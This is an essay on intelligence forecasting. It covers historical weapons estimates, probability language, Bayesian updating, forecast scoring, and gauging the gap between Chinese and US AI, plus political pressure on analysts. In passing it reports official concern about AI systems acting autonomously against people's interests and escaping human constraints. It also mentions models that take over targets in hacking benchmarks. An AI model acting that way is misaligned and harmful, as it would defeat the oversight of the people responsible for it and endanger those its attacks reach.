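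But the agencies explained in a footnote that "nuclear weapons programme" meant weapon design and secret enrichment. Iran was still openly enriching uranium at Natanz, and producing the material is the hardest part of making a bomb. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told senators in February 2008 that the part Iran had halted was probably the least significant. Many readers had taken the estimate to mean that the danger was over, and George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that it tied his hands on military action. The agencies were right about what Iran had stopped, but nobody could tell from that what its leaders would decide once they had enough uranium, or whether a president should attack, negotiate or wait.

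### What the errors have in common

| Case and date | Judgement | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939–44 | Germany level or ahead | No working reactor by 1945 | Too high |
| Soviet bomb, July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | Test on 29 August 1949 | Too late |
| Soviet ICBMs, early 1960 | 140–200 on launchers by mid-1961 | Four, plus a couple of test pads | Far too high |
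| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s and 1980s | Suspected, but scale unknown | Tens of thousands of staff | Far too low |
| Fifth Generation, 1983 (public alarm) | Japan could dominate a new knowledge industry | Machines worked, almost no sales | Too high |
| Long-range missiles, 1995 | No new threat to the 48 states for 15 years | First North Korean ICBM test in 2017 | Right |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | Possible about five years after a decision | First test 19 years after the report | Too early, if North Korea had already decided |
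| Iraq, October 2002 | Chemical and biological weapons, probably a nuclear one within the decade | No stockpiles or active nuclear programme | Far too high |
| Iran, November 2007 | Weapons work halted in 2003 | UN inspectors broadly agreed in 2015 | Right, but widely misread |

Estimates err in both directions, so a government cannot correct them by always adding or subtracting a few years. Correcting for the last mistake is just as dangerous. Analysts who had missed Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 overestimated it in 2002. If they had learned from that error to assume that suspected weapons factories were empty, they would have struggled to find Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program.

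In almost every case, outsiders could see a programme's inputs more easily than its results. They knew about Germany's physicists, Soviet factories and Japan's budget. The comparable inputs for AI are chips and data centres, but inputs don't guarantee success. The German and Japanese projects had good people and equipment and still failed. McCarthy's assessment was better because he identified the hardest part of the problem and asked who was working on it. An analyst could ask the same question about a Chinese lab.

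Analysts misread a lack of evidence about both Soviet graphite and Iraqi weapons. In 1949 they gave too much weight to the absence of rumours about Soviet graphite, although they had few sources who could have heard any. In 2002 they took the lack of evidence of Iraqi weapons as proof of concealment. Peierls handled the problem better, because he first worked out how a crash programme would affect German universities and then checked for those effects. A lack of evidence is informative only when a real programme would probably have left signs that someone was in a position to detect.

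Even a sound technical estimate can mislead readers about what a rival has decided to do. Soviet factories could probably have built many more ICBMs by 1961, but Soviet leaders chose not to. Iran had halted its weapons work and could have restarted it. If a rival could have a capability by some date, readers of the estimate also need to know which decisions would have to come first and whether there is any evidence that the rival has made them.

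These nine cases cannot show how often intelligence agencies are right. Historians and official inquiries study disasters, not estimates that correctly predicted little would happen. Governments also choose which files to release, as the 26 missing pages on Japan's computers show. Studies that score large numbers of forecasts are a better guide to overall accuracy. The famous cases show how an assessment can go wrong, and several went wrong in similar ways even though they involved different agencies and technologies.

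Unlike most of these technologies, AI is mostly in private hands, and it is harder for its own makers to predict. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that new abilities can surprise even the people who build a model. Soviet physicists in 1949 knew roughly how close they were to a bomb, and a well-placed spy could have found out from them. A lab that is still training a model may not know what the model will be able to do, in which case a spy could not learn it from the lab.

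Analysts of AI can at least test many of a rival's finished models. But they have no equivalent of the radioactive dust that settled the argument over the Soviet bomb, since no single test would convince everyone that a country had reached AGI. They also have less time to correct a mistake. The agencies took about 19 months to replace their projection of 140 to 200 Soviet missiles, more than twice the six to nine months by which Chinese models trailed American ones in late 2026.

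## Stating a judgement in probabilities and revising it

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies issued an estimate on whether Soviet satellite states would invade Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Stalin. They called an attack that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, said about 65% in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

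The board had agreed on a two-word phrase but disagreed about how likely an invasion was. Officials might order a contingency plan if the chance was 20%, but start shipping weapons if it was 80%. A follow-up estimate that spring repeated the phrase. No invasion came, but this doesn't show which board member was right, because an event with a 65% chance of happening still doesn't happen about one time in three.

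Kent and his colleague Max Foster proposed fixed meanings for a few terms. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin on either side. They wanted to keep "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases like "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision, and others laughed at the proposal. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey that supported Kent's worry. Respondents generally agreed on "probable" and its near equivalents but disagreed widely about other terms.

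### The official scales

The US and UK governments now use scales much like Kent's. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets the American scale. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British scale, called the Probability Yardstick.

| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
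|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

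Probability words can still mislead an ally. An analyst who puts a danger at 43% would call it "unlikely" in Washington and a "realistic possibility" in London, and the British minister would probably worry more. The British guidance recommends words over exact figures because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look more precise than it is. Printing the probability range beside the word would avoid most of these problems.

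A probability scale doesn't help if the event is vague. In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, American agencies wrote that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. Nobody will be able to score that sentence in 2030, because it describes an aim, gives no probability of success and leaves "leader" undefined. A testable version, with an invented probability, might read: "It is very unlikely (15%) that on 31 December 2030 the publicly released model with the highest overall score under CAISI's method will come from a Chinese developer." The drafters would also have to name a substitute in case CAISI no longer exists, and write separate judgements about chips and military use.

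Readers would have to wait four years to check that forecast, so the paper should also include one they can check sooner. For example, analysts could give a 60% chance that by 31 March 2027 a Chinese model will take over its target in at least 20 of the 41 ExploitBench hacking tests, the level the best American models had reached by July 2026.

People in the industry often give a date but no threshold. In June 2026 Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Whether he was judged right on 31 December could depend on the test, because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had already almost matched Mythos Preview in school competition mathematics but had done far worse on ExploitBench.

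### Why confidence is a separate rating

Suppose analysts estimate a 50% chance that a foreign lab will release its next model by June. They may have tracked the lab's last 20 releases, half of which came on time, or they may know nothing about the lab and have no reason to lean either way. One overheard remark from an engineer should barely change the first estimate but could change the second a lot. A confidence level shows readers how well the evidence supports the estimate.

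British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because someone who reads "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" may think that an attack is unlikely.

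In practice the two ratings are hard to separate. A critique from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, gives the example of an analyst who thinks one country will "almost certainly" invade another but has low confidence in the judgement. That combination makes no sense, because weak evidence cannot justify near certainty. According to the critique, American agencies also used different criteria for the confidence levels and seemed to default to "moderate" for most products. Its options for reform included abolishing the levels.

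The reason for a confidence level is more useful than a label such as "moderate". If agencies judge that Chinese models are six to nine months behind, but their testers have seen only released models, stating that limitation helps a minister weigh the judgement and helps the agencies decide what to collect next.

### How far new evidence should move a judgement

The numbers in the next two examples are invented. Analysts think there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret programme to build AI for attacking power grids. They then learn that the rival's leading specialists in grid control have stopped publishing. They judge that this would happen in 60% of cases where such a programme existed. They put the figure at 20% where it did not, because specialists also stop publishing when they move to industry or lose their funding. The specialists are therefore three times as likely to stop publishing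 if the programme exists.

Imagine 100 countries in this position. Twenty have a programme, and in 12 of them the specialists go quiet. Eighty have none, and in 16 of those the specialists go quiet anyway. So 12 of the 28 countries with silent specialists have a programme, or about 43%. Analysts can get the same answer faster with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

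A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 4, which is 3/7, or 43%.

The estimated risk has more than doubled, from 20% to 43%, but both figures can be called "unlikely" on the American scale. A reader who saw only that word could miss the revision.

A second, independent indicator of the same strength would raise the figure to about 69%. But if the analysts next notice that the same specialists have stopped appearing at conferences, they have learned almost nothing new, because people who stop publishing usually stop giving talks as well. Treating the two observations as independent would count mostly the same evidence twice.

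In the second example, analysts put the chance of a hidden programme at 30%, then search for it and find nothing. In 100 such cases, 30 would involve a real programme. If the search detects real programmes 60% of the time, it would miss 12 of those 30 and also find nothing in the 70 cases without a programme. A programme therefore exists in 12 of the 82 cases where the search finds nothing, so the estimate falls to about 15%. If the search detects real programmes only 20% of the time, it would miss 24 of the 30, and the estimate would fall only to about 26% (24 of 94).

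| Chance that the search would find a real programme | Suspicion before | Suspicion after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | about 15% |
| 20% | 30% | about 26% |

Finding nothing is therefore evidence that a capability doesn't exist, but that evidence is only as strong as the search. Before reporting that they found nothing, analysts should estimate how likely the search was to detect the capability if it existed. If they can't choose between 20% and 60% for that estimate, they should report the resulting range for their judgement, 15% to 26%. Repeating a search helps only if the second attempt could succeed where the first failed, so a second set of satellite pictures won't help to find a data centre inside a mountain.

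If the search never produces false alarms, finding nothing can't raise the suspicion above its initial 30%, however skilled the rival is at hiding. Good concealment is a reason to lower the estimated chance that the search would detect anything, which leaves the suspicion close to 30%. The analysts who took Iraq's lack of visible weapons as a sign of deception went further and treated finding nothing as grounds for more suspicion.

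### Too little, too late, and then too much

Updating a probability as evidence arrives should produce many small revisions, but agencies rarely make them. One cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from an existing figure and adjust it too little. Another is the work of coordinating between agencies, which seldom reopen an agreed text to move a probability from 20% to 25%. Small changes therefore accumulate until something forces a large revision.

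Analysts may also fear that a changed number will look like an admission of error. To counter this, the American directive requires them to say how a major judgement differs from earlier ones and what new information or reasoning changed it. The rule is good, but it makes leaving a judgement unchanged slightly easier than revising it, because in recurring reports analysts must point out changes but need not mention that a judgement has stayed the same.

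Overconfidence slows revision too. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgements. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better by making every judgement less certain. Suppose an official is 95% sure of a claim when the evidence justifies 60%. If a new indicator is three times as likely to appear when the claim is false as when it is true, the estimate should fall to 33%, but an official who starts at 95% and updates correctly will only reach 86%.

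The officials Friedman surveyed were giving quick answers rather than drafting estimates that others would review, so their scores reflect their unaided judgement. They were especially prone to false positives, meaning they believed things that were untrue. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence, which suggests that it takes little effort to reduce, at least for a while.

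After a public failure, agencies can overcorrect. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, compare this to moving the threshold for crying wolf. Analysts whom politicians have blamed for missing a danger start to report weaker signs of danger. They catch more real threats only by raising more false alarms, because they have not become any better at telling the two apart.

### Indicators, hypotheses and rival teams

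Analysts who choose indicators in advance commit to what would change their minds before they know which way the evidence will point. The American directive asks them to name indicators that would change their judgements. They should also write down how often each would appear if there were no programme, as in the worked example. A new substation near a data centre, for instance, is weak evidence of a programme if many ordinary data centres have one. Mengesha and colleagues add that people can still disagree about whether an agreed threshold has been crossed, which is another reason to define it by a published test or a measurable quantity.

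Another common technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. Analysts list every plausible explanation, mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop them from looking only for evidence that supports the explanation they already favour.

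The evidence for this method is weak. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that agencies adopted such techniques without testing them, on the word of respected insiders, and that some may make analysis worse. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites experiments in which British analysts showed little of the bias the method is meant to correct. The scoring can also lead analysts to discard useful evidence. The grid specialists' silence is consistent with both a secret programme and no programme, so an analyst who marked only consistency would set it aside, even though it should move the estimate from 20% to 43%. Listing the alternatives is still worthwhile if analysts then ask how likely the evidence is under each.

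Agencies can also ask a rival team to challenge their view. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders write their own assessments of Soviet strategic forces from the same secret material his analysts used. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims, which became known as Team B. Most of its members already thought the CIA complacent. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

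Team B fairly complained that the CIA's analysts were mirror-imaging when they judged Soviet views on nuclear weapons, but its own specific claims were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. It found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, yet suggested that one might be in service. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's estimates had also overstated the pace of Soviet nuclear modernisation.

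The exercise pushed toward greater alarm because the challengers all came from one side of the debate. If the CIA had been too alarmed instead of too relaxed, Team B would have made the error worse. A similar exercise on Chinese AI would need one team to argue that China is further ahead than the agencies believe and another to argue that it is further behind. Both teams should have to write forecasts that somebody can later score.

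### Keeping score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

The best-known study of real intelligence forecasts comes from Canada, where Alan Barnes ran a government division covering the Middle East and Africa and had its analysts record a numerical probability for each verbal one. The numbers did not appear in the reports sent to readers, as David Mandel explains in Policy Options, but they made it possible to score the forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from March 2005 to December 2011.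 In about 94% of them, analysts had given the actual outcome a probability above 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074.

The Canadian analysts were underconfident, unlike Friedman's officials, who were overconfident. They hedged most on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes showed that a manager could correct much of this by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by reading 75% as 90%. That cut the average distance between the forecasts and the true frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to under five. The correction suits only this group, and would have made the forecasts of Friedman's officials worse.

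The results are weak evidence about forecasts for a programme that is four to seven years from success. Tetlock and Mellers point out that 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year, and that more than half were so easy that analysts got them almost perfectly right. Political experts in Tetlock's earlier studies, whose forecasts often ran five years or more, did much worse. The Canadian sample was also smaller because about a fifth of the numerical forecasts described events too loosely to tell clearly whether they had happened, and others used words like "could" with no number attached. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes could code only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, and again found them accurate but underconfident.

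Friedman summarises a study by Nicholas Miller that is a closer match for AI. Miller scored 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation from American National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Agencies can evidently get better at judging unfinished weapons programmes, though over decades.

Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations still do not track their accuracy. When reports give no numerical probabilities, outsiders have to guess how likely the writers thought an event was. One study asked readers what probabilities American intelligence reports implied, then compared their answers with a prediction market in which officials traded on the outcomes of events. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on that study, found that the readers' answers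 closely tracked their own opinions, so the comparison may have tested those opinions more than the reports.

Forecasting tournaments have supplied better data. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. Training, teamwork and frequent updating were associated with greater accuracy, but slow coordination discourages such updating.

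AI could make it easier to update forecasts frequently. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median of a group of elite human forecasters on one leaderboard of the ForecastBench test. By April only one did, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), which attributed the brief parity to noise and noted that the leaderboard used the type of question that most favours AI. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it had a motive to find fault, and later results have been better for AI. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, for the forecasting site Metaculus, that a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters were statistically tied on questions from May to August 2026.

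An agency could therefore have software update hundreds of forecasts overnight and send an analyst only those that changed. This would help most with questions that public information can answer within months. Nobody has yet shown that AI can forecast a rival's secret programme several years ahead, and a rival could try to mislead the software by planting false reports online.

### What DeepSeek R1 and Mythos changed

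Before 2025, some prominent Americans put China years behind in AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, thought the American lead was two to three years, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. Late in 2024 he said that Alibaba's Qwen and another new Chinese model had changed his mind. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had been convinced China was two to two and a half years behind but was "now wrong".

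Most of Washington changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Schmidt called DeepSeek's rise "a turning point", according to the state broadcaster CGTN's *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek 'turning point' for AI race* (2025). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two, according to Lim's *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S* (2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, gave a smaller estimate, saying that since DeepSeek's launch the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead" in models, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*.

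They were right to stop measuring the lag in years. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, which had first appeared about four months earlier, and a lab two years behind could hardly have built it. But the revision was overdue. By Epoch AI's count, the lag had never exceeded 14 months since 2023, so the estimate of "two to three years" had been too long for some time, and Schmidt had found enough evidence to drop it before R1 existed.

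R1 was much weaker evidence that China was about to take the lead. A fast follower would release a model like R1, and so would a country about to overtake the leader, so the release should have changed that judgement very little. Qian argues that many Americans are still living in the "DeepSeek shock". They seem to have revised their judgement of whether China was about to take the lead too much.

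Officials kept using Sacks's estimate of three to six months. TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind* reports that he repeated it at an Amazon conference in Washington. On 14 April 2026, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the model a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead, but still put the lead at three to six months, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). If Mythos was revolutionary, the lead should have grown. That same month CAISI, also part of the US government, tested DeepSeek's newest model and found it about eight months behind. Officials may have kept repeating the earlier estimate because they were used to it.

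Mythos justified a larger estimate of the American lead in hacking, where it scored far above any Chinese model that CAISI tested, but not in graduate-level science, where the scores were almost level. Chinese analysts had even less evidence. They could not test Mythos Preview, and ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* notes that Claude models are officially unavailable in China anyway, so they had to rely largely on the developer's own account. They should have raised their estimate of American hacking ability that month, but given it a low confidence rating.

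Three months later the mood in Washington reversed. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Sacks called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had topped Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of coding ability, for the first time. He also warned that America could lose the race. First place on one coding leaderboard is modest evidence of overall capability, and British and American testers soon found Kimi K3 well behind in hacking. Sacks was also using the model to argue for light regulation, so he had a reason to read it as a warning.

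When China Daily reported the 3% gap in October, it added that more Chinese developers were now matching DeepSeek's advances. That deserved more attention than the percentage, because similar results from several companies are better evidence of what China can do than one strong model, which could come from an exceptional team or a lucky training run.

### How quickly an estimate expires

GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation* quotes an analyst, McGuire, who expected Anthropic to have a model twice as powerful as Mythos within four months and eight times as powerful within a year. At that pace, an estimate that took six months to coordinate would describe models about a third as powerful as those in use when it reached the president. These figures are only illustrative, because "powerful" has no agreed unit.

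Some judgements last longer than others. Kimi K3's third place in one widely used ranking was out of date within two months. A forecast of how much advanced memory Huawei can obtain in 2028 may hold for a year or more, because factories take years to build. Agencies could give each judgement an expiry date and list the events that would make it expire sooner, such as a new frontier model or a change in export controls.

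An estimate of how far a rival lags can stay accurate longer than a claim about what the rival cannot do. The claim "No Chinese model can do this" may be true for only a few months after an American model first does it. The estimate "Chinese models reach the American level about seven months later" has stayed roughly right since 2023, although both countries have replaced every model that analysts first used to measure the lag.

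## Telling leaders, the public and the rival

Officials may have to present the same judgement about a rival's AI to ministers, voters and the rival's government, and wording that helps with one audience can do harm with another. The ministers in the invented case need to know which parts of their power grid an AI model could switch off. Publishing that list to win support for repairs would also show the rival what to target. If the ministers tell voters that the country is in a race, they may get the money for repairs, but the rival may decide that it is in a race too.

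### Leaders who wait for certainty

Governments often receive a correct warning and do little about it. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses a four-step chain from the strategist Thomas Mahnken to show where warnings fail. Agencies can miss what an enemy is doing, analysts can misread it, leaders can decide not to act, and leaders can act wrongly. Better intelligence helps only with the first two failures.

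Copple once sat in on a meeting where American officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning", a sign that plainly shows a war is about to start, and came no closer to agreeing. Yet many plans depend on such a sign. Before October 1973, Israel expected 48 hours' clear notice of an Egyptian attack, enough time to call up its reserves. Its intelligence officers watched Egypt's airfields because they assumed a war would open with bombing raids, but Egypt had decided to send ground forces across the Suez Canal instead. Egypt had held exercises near the canal every year, so troops there looked normal, and two days before the attack it sent some reservists home. Israel began a partial call-up only on the morning of the attack.

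American commanders in Hawaii in 1941 also had plenty of warning. An admiral had written a year earlier that Japan's first attack would probably be an air strike on Pearl Harbor, and on 27 November the Navy sent a formal war warning. But the two commanders waited for information that would make the right response clearer. Copple concludes that planners should prepare plans that take effect while warning is still ambiguous.

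In all these cases the attack came, so the signals look clearer now than they did then. Even so, Copple's argument applies more strongly to AI. Israel could at least recognise an Egyptian army crossing the canal, whereas a model able to black out a city might first appear as an ordinary product release with better scores than the last.

Crises already under way also draw leaders' attention away from distant ones. When Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented the annual threat assessment to senators in March 2026, the United States was at war with Iran, and they had more urgent things to ask about than the state of AI in 2031. Her office's opening statement (ODNI, 2026) covers migration, drug gangs and terrorism before technology, and has two paragraphs on AI outside its discussion of cyber attacks.

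Preparing also costs money now, while the benefit may come under a later government. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. A minister who understands a warning may therefore still have good electoral reasons to leave it to a successor.

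### Crying wolf

Officials sometimes hold back a warning because they fear that, if nothing happens, nobody will believe the next one. Israel's experience gives this fear some support. In May 1973 its army mobilised at considerable expense after signs of an Egyptian attack, against the advice of the head of military intelligence, who thought war unlikely. No attack came, and he was just as confident in October, when Egypt did attack.

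Weather warnings provide better evidence, because there are thousands of them. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Studies of hurricanes are more reassuring. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two storms in 1996 and found that needless evacuations had done little to stop people from leaving again. People can apparently forgive a false alarm when they can see that the danger was real and the storm merely turned, but the public can't see whether a secret assessment of a foreign laboratory was based on a real danger.

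People who fear false alarms also misjudge what counts as one, because a warning can be worth acting on even if no attack follows. Suppose repairing hospital software would cost £50 million and prevent £1 billion of damage if an attack came. The repair is worth the money at any probability above 5%. If analysts put the chance at 10%, ministers should pay, and nine times out of ten there will be no attack. A newspaper could call each of those nine warnings a false alarm, even though paying for the repair was the right decision every time. Good defences make warnings look false even more often, because an attacker who expects to fail may never try.

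In experiments published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that people trusted forecasts more, and made better decisions with them, when the forecasts included a probability. Giving a probability also helps officials stay credible, because a warning of a 10% risk is not proved wrong when nothing happens. An official who instead announces that China is about to take the lead in AI, as some Americans did after DeepSeek R1 and again after Kimi K3, loses credibility each time that doesn't happen.

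### Two public assessments compared

American law requires the intelligence agencies to publish an unclassified assessment of worldwide threats every year, which is the closest thing the public has to an official estimate of Chinese AI. The table compares the AI passages in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) with those in the next edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026).

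| Subject | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the document | Part of the chapter on China | Half of a new chapter on technology, with quantum computing |
| China's goal for 2030 | China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power | China "aims to displace" the United States as global AI leader |
| Chance that China succeeds | Not given | Not given |
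| China's methods | For technology in general: state direction of private firms, investment, recruitment, theft, sanctions evasion | Talent, data, government funding, foreign partnerships |
| Chinese military use | The armed forces "probably" plan to use language models for fake news, false personas and attack networks | Nothing specific to China in the AI section |
| Human control of AI | Not mentioned | "Essential" |
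| Date for AGI or anything like it | Not given | Not given |

The agencies dropped "almost certainly", their strongest probability term, from the sentence about 2030. The phrase described how likely it was that China had a strategy, not how likely the strategy was to succeed, so dropping it matters less than it might seem. China had already published a plan with that date in 2017. Many readers never saw the qualifier. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, for example, reported in 2025 without qualification that Beijing was seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. Neither edition gives China's chance of success, which would be more useful to a policymaker.

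In 2025 the agencies treated AI as something China was doing, but in 2026 they gave it a chapter of its own and described risks from the technology itself, including the autonomy of AI systems. They wrote that people must keep control of both the machines and how they are used. Gabbard went further in her opening statement, referring to machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". China's *Qiushi* essay on AI escaping human constraints came eight months later. Neither the assessment nor Gabbard's statement gives a probability for such a loss of control, or discusses whether it would be more likely in a Chinese laboratory or an American one.

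ODNI also wrote in the statement that "even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", widespread use of AI would still carry risks. Senators might reasonably have asked how likely the agencies thought China was to do so.

Neither document gives a date for advanced AI. This is only partly because both are meant to cover threats "primarily during the next year", since the 2026 edition looks further ahead on other subjects. In it, the agencies projected that the number of missiles able to reach the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They also wrote that Iran, before the war, could have developed a usable intercontinental missile by 2035 if it had decided to. On quantum computing, they admitted that the timeframe was unclear and listed the technical obstacles. They could have made a conditional estimate for AI too, or at least admitted their uncertainty.

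At the March 2025 hearing, Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, complained that the agencies had left climate change out of that year's assessment, though earlier editions had treated it as a security threat. Gabbard replied that she had concentrated on the most direct and critical dangers. That focus also makes it easy to leave out slow developments in AI. The Cipher Brief has complained that Washington sees Chinese AI as a state-directed monolith. This criticism fits the 2025 assessment, which refers to "state direction of the private sector", better than the 2026 one.

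The documents' defenders reasonably argue that an unclassified summary can't include the best evidence, and the National Intelligence Council gives policymakers more information in secret. A published date for AGI would also look far more certain than it was, and lobbyists on every side would quote it for years. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, the agencies warned against both treating every problem as a direct threat and underrating real threats, which is sound advice for AI.

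The yearly timetable is harder to defend. The agencies stopped collecting information for the 2026 edition on 14 March. Within weeks, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its large improvement in hacking ability. This left the official public account of AI out of date, with the next edition almost a year away.

### Threat inflation and its opposite

Threat inflation means describing a danger as larger or more urgent than a disinterested analyst would. The missile gap and Iraq are the standard American examples. In a 2004 study of the Iraq case, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued that public debate fails to correct inflated claims because the government controls the secret information and journalists treat its officials as the most authoritative sources. Voters likewise have to rely on the government's account of what is inside a foreign laboratory.

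Many groups gain when Americans believe they are in a close AI race with China. Agencies and armed services can ask for larger budgets. AI companies can ask for lighter regulation, more electricity and protection from cheaper competitors. Politicians can accuse opponents of weakness. None of them has to lie to make the race look close. For example, an agency that pays more attention to alarming reports than to dull ones will produce an alarming picture even if every statement in it is true.

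Analysts also have a career incentive to overstate threats. After a surprise attack, an inquiry will look for the analyst who played down the danger, but there is seldom an inquiry when a feared weapon never appears and the wasted money is spread over a whole country.

Some powerful interests, however, favour a less alarming account of Chinese AI. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China. American start-ups use Chinese models because they are cheap, and in July 2026 dozens of them urged the Trump administration to be cautious about restricting foreign models, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. A president preparing for a summit may also prefer not to hear that the other side is cheating. The argument from interests therefore cannot show by itself that officials exaggerate Chinese AI, but it can help readers decide whose claims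 to check.

Understating threats has led to deaths as well as financial losses. Early in 2022 American and British agencies warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, and published much of what they knew. Copple writes that France and Germany were caught off guard because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. One reason for their doubts was that the American and British governments had confidently overstated the threat from Iraq in 2002. This is the best evidence in intelligence that exaggerating one threat makes it harder to convince allies of a real one later.

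Independent measurement is the most practical check. CAISI works for the same government whose officials talk of a race, yet it found a wider gap between American and Chinese models than those officials were quoting. It also published its method, so outsiders could see how it reached that result, while the annual threat assessment gives them nothing comparable.

### Pressure on American analysts

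A more direct danger is that officials punish analysts for unwelcome answers. The dismissal of the National Intelligence Council's two leaders in May 2025, described earlier, followed a request to change a document on Venezuela. Emails later made public show that Joe Kent, then Gabbard's acting chief of staff, asked analysts in April to rewrite some of it so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. The analysts kept their main finding.

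In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Trump announced that they were "obliterated". A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency report, which leaked within days, estimated that the attack had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. That August, Hegseth removed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, without giving a detailed public reason. In her written statement of March 2026, Gabbard told senators that the bombing had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme. The agencies may have had good evidence for that by then, but an analyst who noticed the president's word in an intelligence statement would have had reason to think that agreeing with him was safer.

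The tone of the annual assessment also changed. Its 2026 foreword credits a successful year at the border to "President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border", while the 2025 foreword doesn't name the president. Such praise makes the document less convincing to foreign governments and to Americans who didn't vote for him, even if it doesn't affect the judgements about chips or models.

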